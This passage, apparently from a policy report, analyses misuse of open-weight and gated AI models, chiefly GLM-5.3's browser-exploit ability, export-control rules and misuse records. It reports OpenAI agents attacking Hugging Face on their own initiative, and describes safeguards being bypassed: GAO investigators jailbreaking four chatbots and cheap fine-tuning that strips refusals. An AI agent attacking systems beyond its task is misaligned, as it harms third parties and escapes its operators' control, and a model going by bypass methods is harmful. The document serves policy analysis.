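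Epoch used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai, and none of them blocked the work. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. A host could in principle have noticed and excluded them by closing the account, but in this case hosted access was no more restrictive than a private copy would have been.

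Mythos Preview had already shown a similar skill. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that Anthropic's public models could also build some with their safeguards off. By the autumn, nobody needed Anthropic's approval to try this. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, and Epoch recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would leave attackers with less to gain whichever model they used.

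### How far open models trail

Before GLM-5.3 was released, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the low end on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The high end comes from a 32-step network attack, where GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

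AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Within about four months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched that jump on attacks against browsers.

Later estimates differ. CAISI put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at 6 to 7 months, using an index that Epoch AI built from several tests. Four months before August is April, the month of Mythos Preview, but 6 to 7 months before is about February, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. If Epoch is right, GLM-5.3 had matched only part of the restricted ability, and the natural experiment compares somewhat different levels of ability.

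Z.ai's own scores partly support the less favorable figure. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks within six hours, while its model card lists 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can do nearly as well as Mythos Preview on one kind of attack and still be some way behind on others, so a single number of months leaves out these differences.

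Open models are also cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt by Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the network attack, and estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts may make up for some of the difference in skill.

In October, Epoch's researchers noted that another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, might be even better at hacking than GLM-5.3, and that its weights were due to be released in early November.

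### PHP2Shell and the autumn disclosures

In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the predicted harm had not come. He judged that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, yet saw little public sign that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected such a leak to cause more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" rather than a new level of danger.

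In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, and Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought these warnings were falsifiable and on course to be proved wrong.

A run of serious flaws in widely used software followed, and people online called it "Black October". It included PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language PHP, and flaws in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. Downloadable models may matter more once such flaws are public. Epoch's Firefox results suggest that somebody with GLM-5.3 who knows roughly where a flaw is might develop an attack within days.

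Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by his earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it. He no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for a period in which the software industry must change how it works, at considerable expense. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He still expects defenders to muddle through. Citing The Wall Street Journal, he notes that emergency security teams are strained but takes this as a sign that the system is working. He says the chaos has so far affected only those running large digital products, though he thinks that could change.

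He mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, reported the day before, but doesn't treat it as proof. Cryptocurrency firms lost large sums to hackers long before these models existed. The number of disclosed flaws is also a poor measure of misuse, because it rises when defenders work harder. A better measure is how many flaws attackers exploited against real victims, and which models they used to do it.

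### Attacks that are delayed or go unseen

Some attackers run open models privately. The Japanese institute cites a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model in a cloud system they had taken over, much as the Chinese-linked group in Google's September report did. Using a hijacked system saves them the price of the chips and hides what they ask the model to do.

Misuse of a private copy leaves little evidence. If the espionage group of 2025 had run a model on its own machines, no provider would have been able to notice. The victims might have discovered the break-ins, but they couldn't have told from a stolen database which model the group had used.

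Lambert's second article found little harm in early October, but it appeared just 63 days after Z.ai's two-week delay ended, and attackers could have been doing a great deal of preparation in that time. Criminal groups have to hear about a model, get it running, fit it into their work and choose targets. Spies may stay inside a network for months before anyone discovers them.

Harm might be invisible for these reasons, but they aren't evidence that it exists, and somebody could use them to dismiss any period without visible harm, however long. But they become weaker with time. If free access to GLM-5.3 made serious attacks much easier, ransom demands, service outages and data theft should eventually increase, and victims notice those without knowing anything about the model. An increase would still be hard to attribute to open weights, because closed models were getting better at hacking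 over the same months.

### The attacker's other costs

The other explanation is that a good hacking model removes only one of several obstacles. Bringing *E* close to zero adds few attempts if the attacker still faces a large *K*, the effort and expense of everything other than getting the model to help.

Anthropic notes in its own study of Firefox and Windows fixes that finding targets, getting an attack to them and avoiding detection all take time and resources, although building the attack used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise. Lambert makes a similar point about Epoch's Firefox result. The attacker still has to set up a website, bring the right victims to it while their browsers are out of date, and then make money from what was stolen without going to prison.

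Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, agrees that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, which includes access brokers, payment channels and markets for cyber-weapons. But he draws the more worrying conclusion that a private AI agent could help with many of these tasks at once, so a few people could manage attacks that used to need a large team.

If Saxe is right, *K* depends on the model. In the invented fraud example, 790 people would try with published weights, and removing the remaining $1,000 of *E* would add only 10. If the model instead did half of the attacker's other work, *K* would drop from $20,000 to $10,000 and 890 would try, an increase of 100. A more capable model could therefore raise misuse substantially even if access to the previous one was already almost free. Attackers would still risk prison and need to launder money, and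 an AI agent probably reduces those obstacles less than it reduces the work of scanning networks.

Defenders can also use the weights. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3, acknowledge that its abilities can help people secure their own systems. This may matter most to small organisations that no gated programme has approved. They still have to install the fixes, and according to jyn.dev, governments should fund that work more than the search for flaws. A commentary in Lawfare similarly calls keeping such models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urges governments to do more to secure computer systems.

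So far the public evidence fits the high-*K* explanation somewhat better than it fits a sudden disaster. Two months after the release, the trouble Lambert described was still confined to those running large digital products. But quiet spying, or attacks on small organisations that never publish their losses, could have increased without leaving much trace.

For two weeks in August 2026, Z.ai kept the public from downloading GLM-5.3. After that, it could turn away only customers of its own service, and it did not stop Epoch's researchers there. Anyone else who wanted to use the model for hacking, and had the skill to set it up, could pay another host about $17 for an attempt on a known flaw or $1,000 for an attack on a Firefox version. Someone who didn't want a host watching could run Flash, with its refusals already removed, on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000.

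## Laws that depend on whether weights are published

When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, it gave up most of its power to keep people from using the model. Publishing the weights of such a model would also exempt it from the export rules that the United States issued in 2025 and China drafted in 2026. The European Union waives part of its AI law for some models with published weights. All three sets of rules are more lenient toward the models that are hardest to keep people from using.

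### The European exemption

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires every developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build products on the model. Article 53 waives this requirement if the developer publishes the weights, together with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and pass on the model.

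The developer loses this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it has published the weights.

A common estimate of the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, and the later training in reasoning added comparatively little. R1 is the better reasoner,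 yet the Act presumes systemic risk only for Llama. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so officials could correct such a case one model at a time.

A developer that licenses its published weights for non-commercial use only also does not get the exemption, although a fraudster can use the file just as easily. In *Untangling AI Openness* (Wisconsin Law Review, 2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma criticise the Act's idea of openness as oversimplified.

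The exemption probably affects misuse less than the threshold does, because the exemption mostly removes paperwork. *Beyond the Binary* warns of a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones face very little. The Act formally avoids this above the threshold, where the safety duties apply to both, but a developer that publishes its weights can't carry out all of those duties after release. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models acknowledges that misuse of published weights is hard to monitor, and encourages developers who publish them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

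### The American rule of January 2025

In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights. Its new category, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, unless the developer had published the weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule left most open-source development outside the controls.

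The test could work oddly for a model like GLM-5.3. Suppose an American company had trained the same model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had also waited two weeks before publishing it. During that time, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to a security firm in India. On the fifteenth day, it could have published them without one, so the legal control would have ended just when criminals could first get the model.

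In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 by sending a letter to Anthropic. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

### China's draft of October 2026

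On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. Some exports would be banned, and others would need a licence. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the commerce ministry's answers to the press.

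Under the draft, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the journalist 荣 (2026) applied the draft to several leading Chinese models.

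| Model | Condition it meets | Weights public? | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion weights | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion weights | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten, with 1.6 trillion weights | Yes | No |

ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu, is the only one of the three models that foreigners can't download, and the only one the draft would control. The control is narrow, because selling access through an API or app does not count as exporting the model. Baidu would need a licence to install ERNIE on the servers of a bank in Singapore, but the same bank could download Kimi K3 without anyone needing a licence.

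The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry's spokesperson as warning that malicious groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure. Yet GLM-5.3, despite its hacking ability, was already public and appears to fall under the exemption.

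The draft would also make future open-source releases easy. The spokesperson said these releases would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as the developer files the paperwork. Officials would have a record of each release but probably little chance to stop one. They had reportedly considered stricter options. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks about measures ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

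### Controlling hosts and chips

Once a model's weights are public, a government that wants to restrict the model has to restrict something else that people need in order to use it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, September 2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, which are steps that many users have to go through and a few companies control.

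Hosting companies are one candidate for preventing abuse of open models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* emphasises the places where people use AI, including cloud services, APIs, and systems for identity checks and monitoring. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. Hosts that watch for abuse could raise *E*, the exclusion cost, for people who depend on them, but so far this is mostly a possibility. None of the hosts that Epoch AI used to attack Firefox with GLM-5.3 stopped the work, and anyone with a private copy can avoid hosts.

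Chips are the other candidate. They are a complement to weights, so weights are worth less to someone who can't get chips. Weights are hard to withhold after publication, but a chip is a private good in Ostrom's sense, since a seller can refuse a buyer and two people can't use its full capacity at once. A port that collects payment for a lighthouse relies on the same kind of control, because it can turn away a ship that hasn't paid. Governments also have more experience with physical goods, and Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically done far worse than those on physical goods.

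The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, found that Chinese companies got around controls on chips by renting advanced chips in data centres outside China instead of importing them.

To close this gap, a government has to control the remote use of chips as well as their sale, for example by requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. If a hypothetical developer released a major model every six months, and losing its rented chips doubled that interval to a year, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six.

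Such a control mostly affects models not yet trained. It could delay the next open model that rivals the best closed ones, giving defenders more time to prepare, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the smaller version of GLM-5.3 on hardware at home. The delay may also be short. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models through more efficient methods, and that chip controls limited Chinese companies' computing power but didn't stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive models.

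### Three proposals for grading access

*Beyond the Binary*, written at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tying a model's openness to how well its developer has shown that releasing it is safe. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, similar to how medical databases like the UK Biobank vet their users. Others could experiment with it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

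Government AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and testing methods. The think tank wants common thresholds because developers now set their own. In 2025 Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general tests of ability. Those tests don't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so the comparison is only suggestive. The institutes have different priorities, and the think tank acknowledges that some might not take on the job.

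Nobel and colleagues grade the openness of eight parts of an AI system separately: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), operational controls and records, the applications built on the model, and the people involved. They weigh the effects of opening each part on safety, innovation, democratic control and national security. They then examine how existing areas of law, such as liability, competition and trade, could treat each part more precisely, and don't propose a single authority to assign grades. This approach would leave many decisions to the courts and agencies that already apply those laws.

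They worry that treating openness as all or nothing makes a ban more likely. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required safety certifications involving post-release duties, such as monitoring, that the publisher of a frontier model's weights could not have met. The eight-part scheme could help lawmakers avoid such accidental bans. It is less useful for ranking misuse, because the parts differ so much in importance. For example, a developer can still ban a fraudster after publishing its source code, but not after publishing its weights.

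*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* comes closest to grading exclusion, because it ranks who may have a model and on what terms, while Solaiman's gradient ranks how much of a model a developer releases. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone could download its deliberately limited models. Tier 2 is for research and business, and would require registration and identity checks that get stricter as models become more capable. Tier 3 is for the most capable models, which only vetted organisations could use and which would not be available for public download.

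Four scores determine the tier: the model's capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of them decides,

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄),

so a developer can't lower the tier of a powerful model by calling it educational. A modest model could also end up in Tier 3 if it works for long periods with authority to act on its own. The proposal prefers independent evaluators, such as national safety institutes, to developers that grade themselves or regulators that set fixed thresholds. Even this graded scheme keeps a line at publication for the most capable models, but it forbids developers to cross that line, whereas the American rule of 2025 and China's draft free a model from control once its developer has crossed it.

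### Whether regulators could apply a graded test

The best argument for the existing line between published and unpublished weights is that anyone can check which side a model is on. A regulator doesn't need the developer's cooperation to see whether a file is available for download, and a company can hardly dispute the answer in court. Companies also know in advance which rules will apply to them.

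Measuring what a model can do is much harder. When Japan's AI Safety Institute changed its software for testing GLM-5.3, the model's score rose more than thirteenfold. China's draft already includes capability tests for AI agents. One would cover planning systems that can split a job into 20 or more subtasks with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of them. Two laboratories that tested a system on different jobs could easily disagree about whether it qualified. The top-ten condition is also unstable, because a rival's new release can push a model to eleventh place without making it any less dangerous.

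A graded system can also be opaque. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's framework for reviewing AI models a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner could not tell which models it covered, and developers who hadn't seen it couldn't plan for its tests.

In the United States, free speech is another obstacle to any test that decides who may publish weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would effectively end open access while doing little about misuse within the country.

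Whether weights are public is easy to check, but that does not justify exempting open models from safety duties. Before publication, a known developer has the only copies, and a regulator could require that developer to test the model first. Once copies are out, little can be enforced against them. China's draft largely gives up the opportunity to require testing by promising automatic licences for new releases. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar view, opposing bans on open models but arguing that their developers should not be excused from reducing risks.

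This also partly answers an objection in R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which asks whether gating one provider controls an ability or only who can use it easily. Limiting who can use it easily still has some value if it deters people who would otherwise have done harm.

A law could combine the two kinds of test by using a simple rule, such as a threshold for training operations, to decide which models need a closer look, and graded tests to decide how developers may release them. The EU Act already does the first part. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recommends using training operations only to set a minimum tier, since efficient models like R1 can do more than their training totals suggest. The graded tests would still have errors, but a regulator could require several testers and make them publish their methods. OpenAI's trial of gpt-oss shows that a developer can test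 a dangerous version of its own model before publishing the weights. However, someone else should set the pass mark, since OpenAI did not disclose the one it used.

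## Comparing the cases: degrees of exclusion against open versus closed

The European, American and Chinese rules all attach consequences to publishing a model's weights. If publication matters most for misuse, open and closed models should have very different misuse records, and ranking the closed ones more finely should add little. The table lists the six cases, with Grok and the downloadable image models on separate rows. *E* is the cost of exclusion for the harmful use, and entries marked (j) are judgements because nobody has published a measurement.

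| Case | Type of release | Who was kept out, and from which use | *E* for a novice | *E* for a capable group | Could the provider withdraw access? | Misuse on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | Internal-only | All outsiders, from every use | Out of reach (j) | Very high: a break-in or a recruited employee (j) | Yes | None known by a person; agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative |
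| Claude Mythos Preview | Gated | Everyone without approval, from every use | High without an inside contact (j) | Moderate: a false application or a stolen account (j) | Yes | A Discord group used it from the first day; no known attack |
| Claude's public models | Public API | Hackers, fraudsters and copiers, from those uses; some countries, from every use | Low for an account, hours for some harmful answers (j) | Moderate: cover stories and replacement accounts (j) | Yes, account by account | Espionage, data theft, and copying campaigns with about 190 million exchanges |
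| Grok's image editing before 9 January 2026 | Public hosted service | Hardly anyone, from sexual deepfakes | Almost nothing (j) | Almost nothing (j) | Yes, but xAI waited | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (estimate) |
| Downloadable image models | Open weights | Nobody with a copy | Low: some equipment and skill (j) | Almost nothing (j) | No | Nearly 35,000 deepfake variants; the preferred tool on some abusers' forums |
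| gpt-oss | Open weights | Everyone, from serious biological harm | Low for a copy without refusals (j) | Low for the same copy; over $1 million to make it more dangerous (j) | No | No count exists (j) |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights after two weeks of gating | The public until 28 August 2026, then nobody with a copy | Moderate: $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware, plus skill (j) | Low: about $1,000 for an attack on Firefox, plus skill (j) | No | Little visible after two months (j) |

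Recorded misuse is most common in the middle of this range, on public hosted services. Few outsiders can reach an internal or gated model, and nobody can count what people do with private copies. The pattern may therefore reflect differences in monitoring as much as differences in harm.

### Why the record is a weak test

Suppose that people commit 1,000 frauds with a model on a public API and another 1,000 with private copies of a different model. If the provider detects 60% of the first group and investigators trace 5% of the second, the record will show 600 frauds against 50. The API will look twelve times as dangerous, although the true numbers are equal. In general,

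*R* = *M* × *d*₁ / *d*₂,

where *R* is the recorded ratio of API misuse to private misuse, *M* is the true ratio, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the shares that somebody detects on the API and on private copies.

Even if private copies were behind three times as many frauds as the API, the record would include 600 frauds from the API and only 150 from private copies. Nobody knows the real detection rates. If *d*₂ could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, then 50 recorded frauds from private copies could represent anywhere from 250 to 5,000 real ones, which is between a quarter and five times as many as from the API.

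Popular models also attract more misuse, whatever their type of release. In another hypothetical case, a hosted service has 80 million users and one in 10,000 misuses it, for a total of 8,000 people. A downloadable model has 400,000 users and one in 1,000 misuses it, for a total of 400. The downloadable model has ten times the misuse rate but one-twentieth as many misusers. More capable models likewise attract more misuse, because attackers expect to gain more from using them.

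Misuse records are hard to compare across kinds of release because developers choose how to release a model partly based on its risks. Anthropic gated Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, whereas OpenAI published gpt-oss after its tests suggested that doing so added little risk. A gated model may attract more determined attackers than a published one even when the gating works well. GLM-5.3 is more informative than the other cases because Z.ai knew it was dangerous and published it anyway.

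The harms also differ in kind. There is no obvious common unit for measuring a stolen government database and a faked photograph, so the harms in the last column of the table can't be added up.

### Evidence from users, the police and forums

Interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram provide evidence that doesn't depend on what providers notice. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes these interviews, held in 2025 and 2026, in which the former members said they had begun using AI years earlier. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study included 57 interviews with 27 people, and that both main factions used AI for help with weapons, planning, secrecy and reviewing missions. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

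All six are ordinary chat services, though DeepSeek also publishes weights. The information came from users, so a provider's better view of its own service can't explain why all six are chat services. But the sample is small, with only 27 former members speaking from memory, and the list of tools doesn't show how often they used each one or how much it helped.

Police can also uncover some misuse. Investigators who seize a computer may find a downloaded model on it as well as a chat history, although a local program may not save its conversations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites investigation logs showing that the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 public cases in which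 AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence, and links them to at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. These totals combine all the tools and don't show how many people would have died without AI. They also omit anyone the police never identified.

Hosted services give providers evidence of misuse, but the ability to monitor users is less valuable if the provider doesn't act on what it finds. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* mentions a shooter who allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting local police, but the company did not do so.

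Evidence from criminal forums is mixed, and the type of crime seems to matter a good deal. The Internet Watch Foundation found that child abusers avoid hosted services, while *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes open models as far less useful to cybercriminals than mainstream ones. Some cybercriminals do make the effort to build their own tools, however. Lin and colleagues found criminals on underground forums sharing methods and scripts for building cheap alternatives to paid malicious AI services.

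Incident databases should be the natural place to settle this, but no published analysis appears to have sorted their incidents by how the developer released the model. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It collects alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor defines incidents differently and separately lists hazards that could plausibly lead to harm. Neither definition depends on how the model was released.

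Doing so would reduce the bias but not remove it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation of studies built on such databases, and quotes a third repository's definition of an incident as something that "becomes public". Quiet misuse of a private copy may never meet that definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that, because people underreport AI harms so heavily, the counts are still a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. A lower bound can help show that a harm is common, but it doesn't help to compare two types of release, since one bound may be close to the true count and the other far below it.

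### Misuse among closed models

The order prediction is that misuse falls as the degree of exclusion rises, even among closed models. The best evidence is Zhipu's switch from Claude Fable to two closed models that its employees thought had weaker safeguards. Because the same people wanted the same thing at about the same time, this comparison avoids most confounders.

None of Anthropic's 2026 hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, which also supports this view, but only weakly, because Fable was so new. Grok adds a case at the careless end of the range, though its one-click feature and X's large audience must have contributed to the number of deepfakes.

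Some evidence suggests that the differences among public chatbots are too small to matter for certain uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, tested the safeguards on four major services. Gliha and Freeman's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) reports that the office's investigators got past all four and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. The services were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the work took less than half a day in May, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). That figure covers all four services, so one may have taken longer to get past than the others. The investigators also faced no risk of arrest, which is part of *E* for a real attacker.

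A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds about 7% of the time. At that rate, safeguards only delay someone who can retry freely, unless the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

The prediction concerns misuse by people, so the Hugging Face break-in does not contradict it. But the break-in does mean that a ranking by difficulty of exclusion does not help predict harm that agents cause on their own initiative.

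The order prediction has moderate support. It holds where safeguards differ enough for attackers to notice, as between Fable and Opus 4.6 for hacking, but there is little sign of it where attackers can get past every service's safeguards in a few hours. Classifying models only as open or closed would have predicted less well here, because Mythos, the ordinary Claude models and Grok would all get the same label.

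### The jump at publication

Under the threshold prediction, publishing weights should cause a bigger jump in misuse than any difference among closed models. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark is relevant because it put the same kinds of request to open-weight and closed models. The group sent almost 2,500 questions about terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with no follow-up questions. About a third of the answers gave more practical help than an ordinary web search would.

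Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, with China's MiniMax close behind. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on the results published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, concludes that the distinction between open and closed models "is not the fault line". Four closed models are too few for a firm comparison, but the open models varied widely, with Falcon3 near the top and two Mistral models near the bottom. For someone who uses a model without modifying it, the developer's care seems to matter more than whether the weights are public.

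Somebody had removed the refusals from two further open models in the test, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. *Guardrails Under Test* cites work in which less than $200 of further training cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight model to about 1%. Casper counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to have no safeguards. For a user who knows to look for one of these, *E* is close to the price of the hardware.

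The same commentary mentions a hosted commercial model that lost its safety behaviour after a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gives API customers a small share of the management right, and that share therefore carries some of the same danger, though the provider can revoke it.

*Guardrails Under Test* argues that the lower *E* will lead to more misuse, because terrorists favour tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and because running a model stripped of its safeguards on private hardware hides the user. The premise about terrorists' preferences comes from *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an earlier article that reached the opposite conclusion and found many of the anticipated threats still hypothetical. The Boko Haram interviews fit neither account very well. Members used AI in combat operations, but the tools they named were well-known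 chat services, which are simpler to use than anything a person has to install.

GLM-5.3 is the most direct test, and the lack of visible harm in its first two months is mild evidence against a large jump. Grok is clearer evidence against one. It is a closed service with hardly any exclusion and was heavily misused, as we would expect if *E* matters and the type of release doesn't. But even this doesn't refute a large jump, because there is no comparable count of misuse for downloaded models.

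The threshold prediction does well for committed child abusers, who fear that a provider might identify them. For crimes like theirs, publication removes the part of *E* that deters people most, and the simpler open or closed label predicts their choice as well as a finer scale would. But the prediction so far lacks support as a general rule about misuse.

### What happens when a substitute appears

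Events in 2026 support the first half of the substitute prediction, that restricting one model works only until an equally able one is easier to obtain. Less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on attacks against browsers. The label "open" is useful here, since published weights were the substitute that mattered most. But Zhipu replaced one closed model with two others, so a rule limited to open substitutes would not have covered that case.

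There is hardly any evidence about the second half, that misuse returns once the substitute is available. Nobody measured how many attacks the restriction on Mythos Preview prevented between April and August, so there is no baseline. A stable number of attacks after August could mean that attackers were slow to switch or, equally, that getting a good hacking model had never been their main difficulty. Security firms that investigate break-ins could help separate these explanations by comparing how many attacks before and after 28 August 2026 exploited newly fixed flaws in programs that GLM-5.3 is known to be good at attacking.

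The forum evidence suggests that the rule itself needs changing. It assumes that a substitute must be equally able, yet the child abusers accept tools several months behind the best. An attacker with a choice of models will pick the one with the largest value of

*G*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ,

where *G*ᵢ is the expected gain from using model *i* and *E*ᵢ is its exclusion cost. In an invented example, a well-guarded hosted model offers a gain of $50,000 at an *E* of $30,000, and a weaker open one offers $40,000 at an *E* of $1,000. The attacker is left with $20,000 from the first and $39,000 from the second, before other costs, and will choose the weaker model.

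A restriction can therefore stop working before rivals have fully caught up. The formula also explains why some cybercriminals stay with mainstream models. Switching to an open model leaves them worse off, even if the download is cheap, if it lowers their gain by more than it reduces *E*. The reduction in *E* is much larger where getting caught would mean a long prison sentence.

### Persons, uses and recall

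A single degree of excludability describes a whole release less well, because a provider that is good at excluding people may be bad at excluding uses, or unable to withdraw access it has already given. The ratings below are all judgements.

| Release | Excluding people | Excluding uses | Recalling access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Model 1 | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
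| Claude Fable 5.2 | Weak | Strong for hacking | Strong |
| Grok before 9 January 2026 | Weak | Weak | Strong but unused |
| gpt-oss | Weak | Weak | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Weak | Weak | None |

Recall deserves its own score because it affects how *E* changes over time. Suppose a hosted model and a published one are equally easy to misuse on the day of release, and each leads to ten attacks a day. After 30 days the hosted model's provider discovers the problem and improves its filters, which cuts that model's attacks to one a day. Over a year the hosted model leads to 300 + 335 = 635 attacks. The published model leads to 3,650, almost six times as many despite having the same *E* at the start, assuming that defences stay the same and the attackers who lost the hosted model give up.

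The assumption that attackers give up is generous. If they could all switch to the published model, the better filters would protect nobody, and recall would be of very little use. Recall is most useful when a model is well ahead of anything people can download, as Mythos Preview was in April.

The open or closed label essentially indicates whether a provider can recall access after granting it, and therefore whether it can correct a mistake. The label is a poor guide to how many mistakes the provider will make, and it leaves out whether the provider is willing to correct them. xAI, for example, was at first unwilling to act.

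### The Belfer Center's predictions

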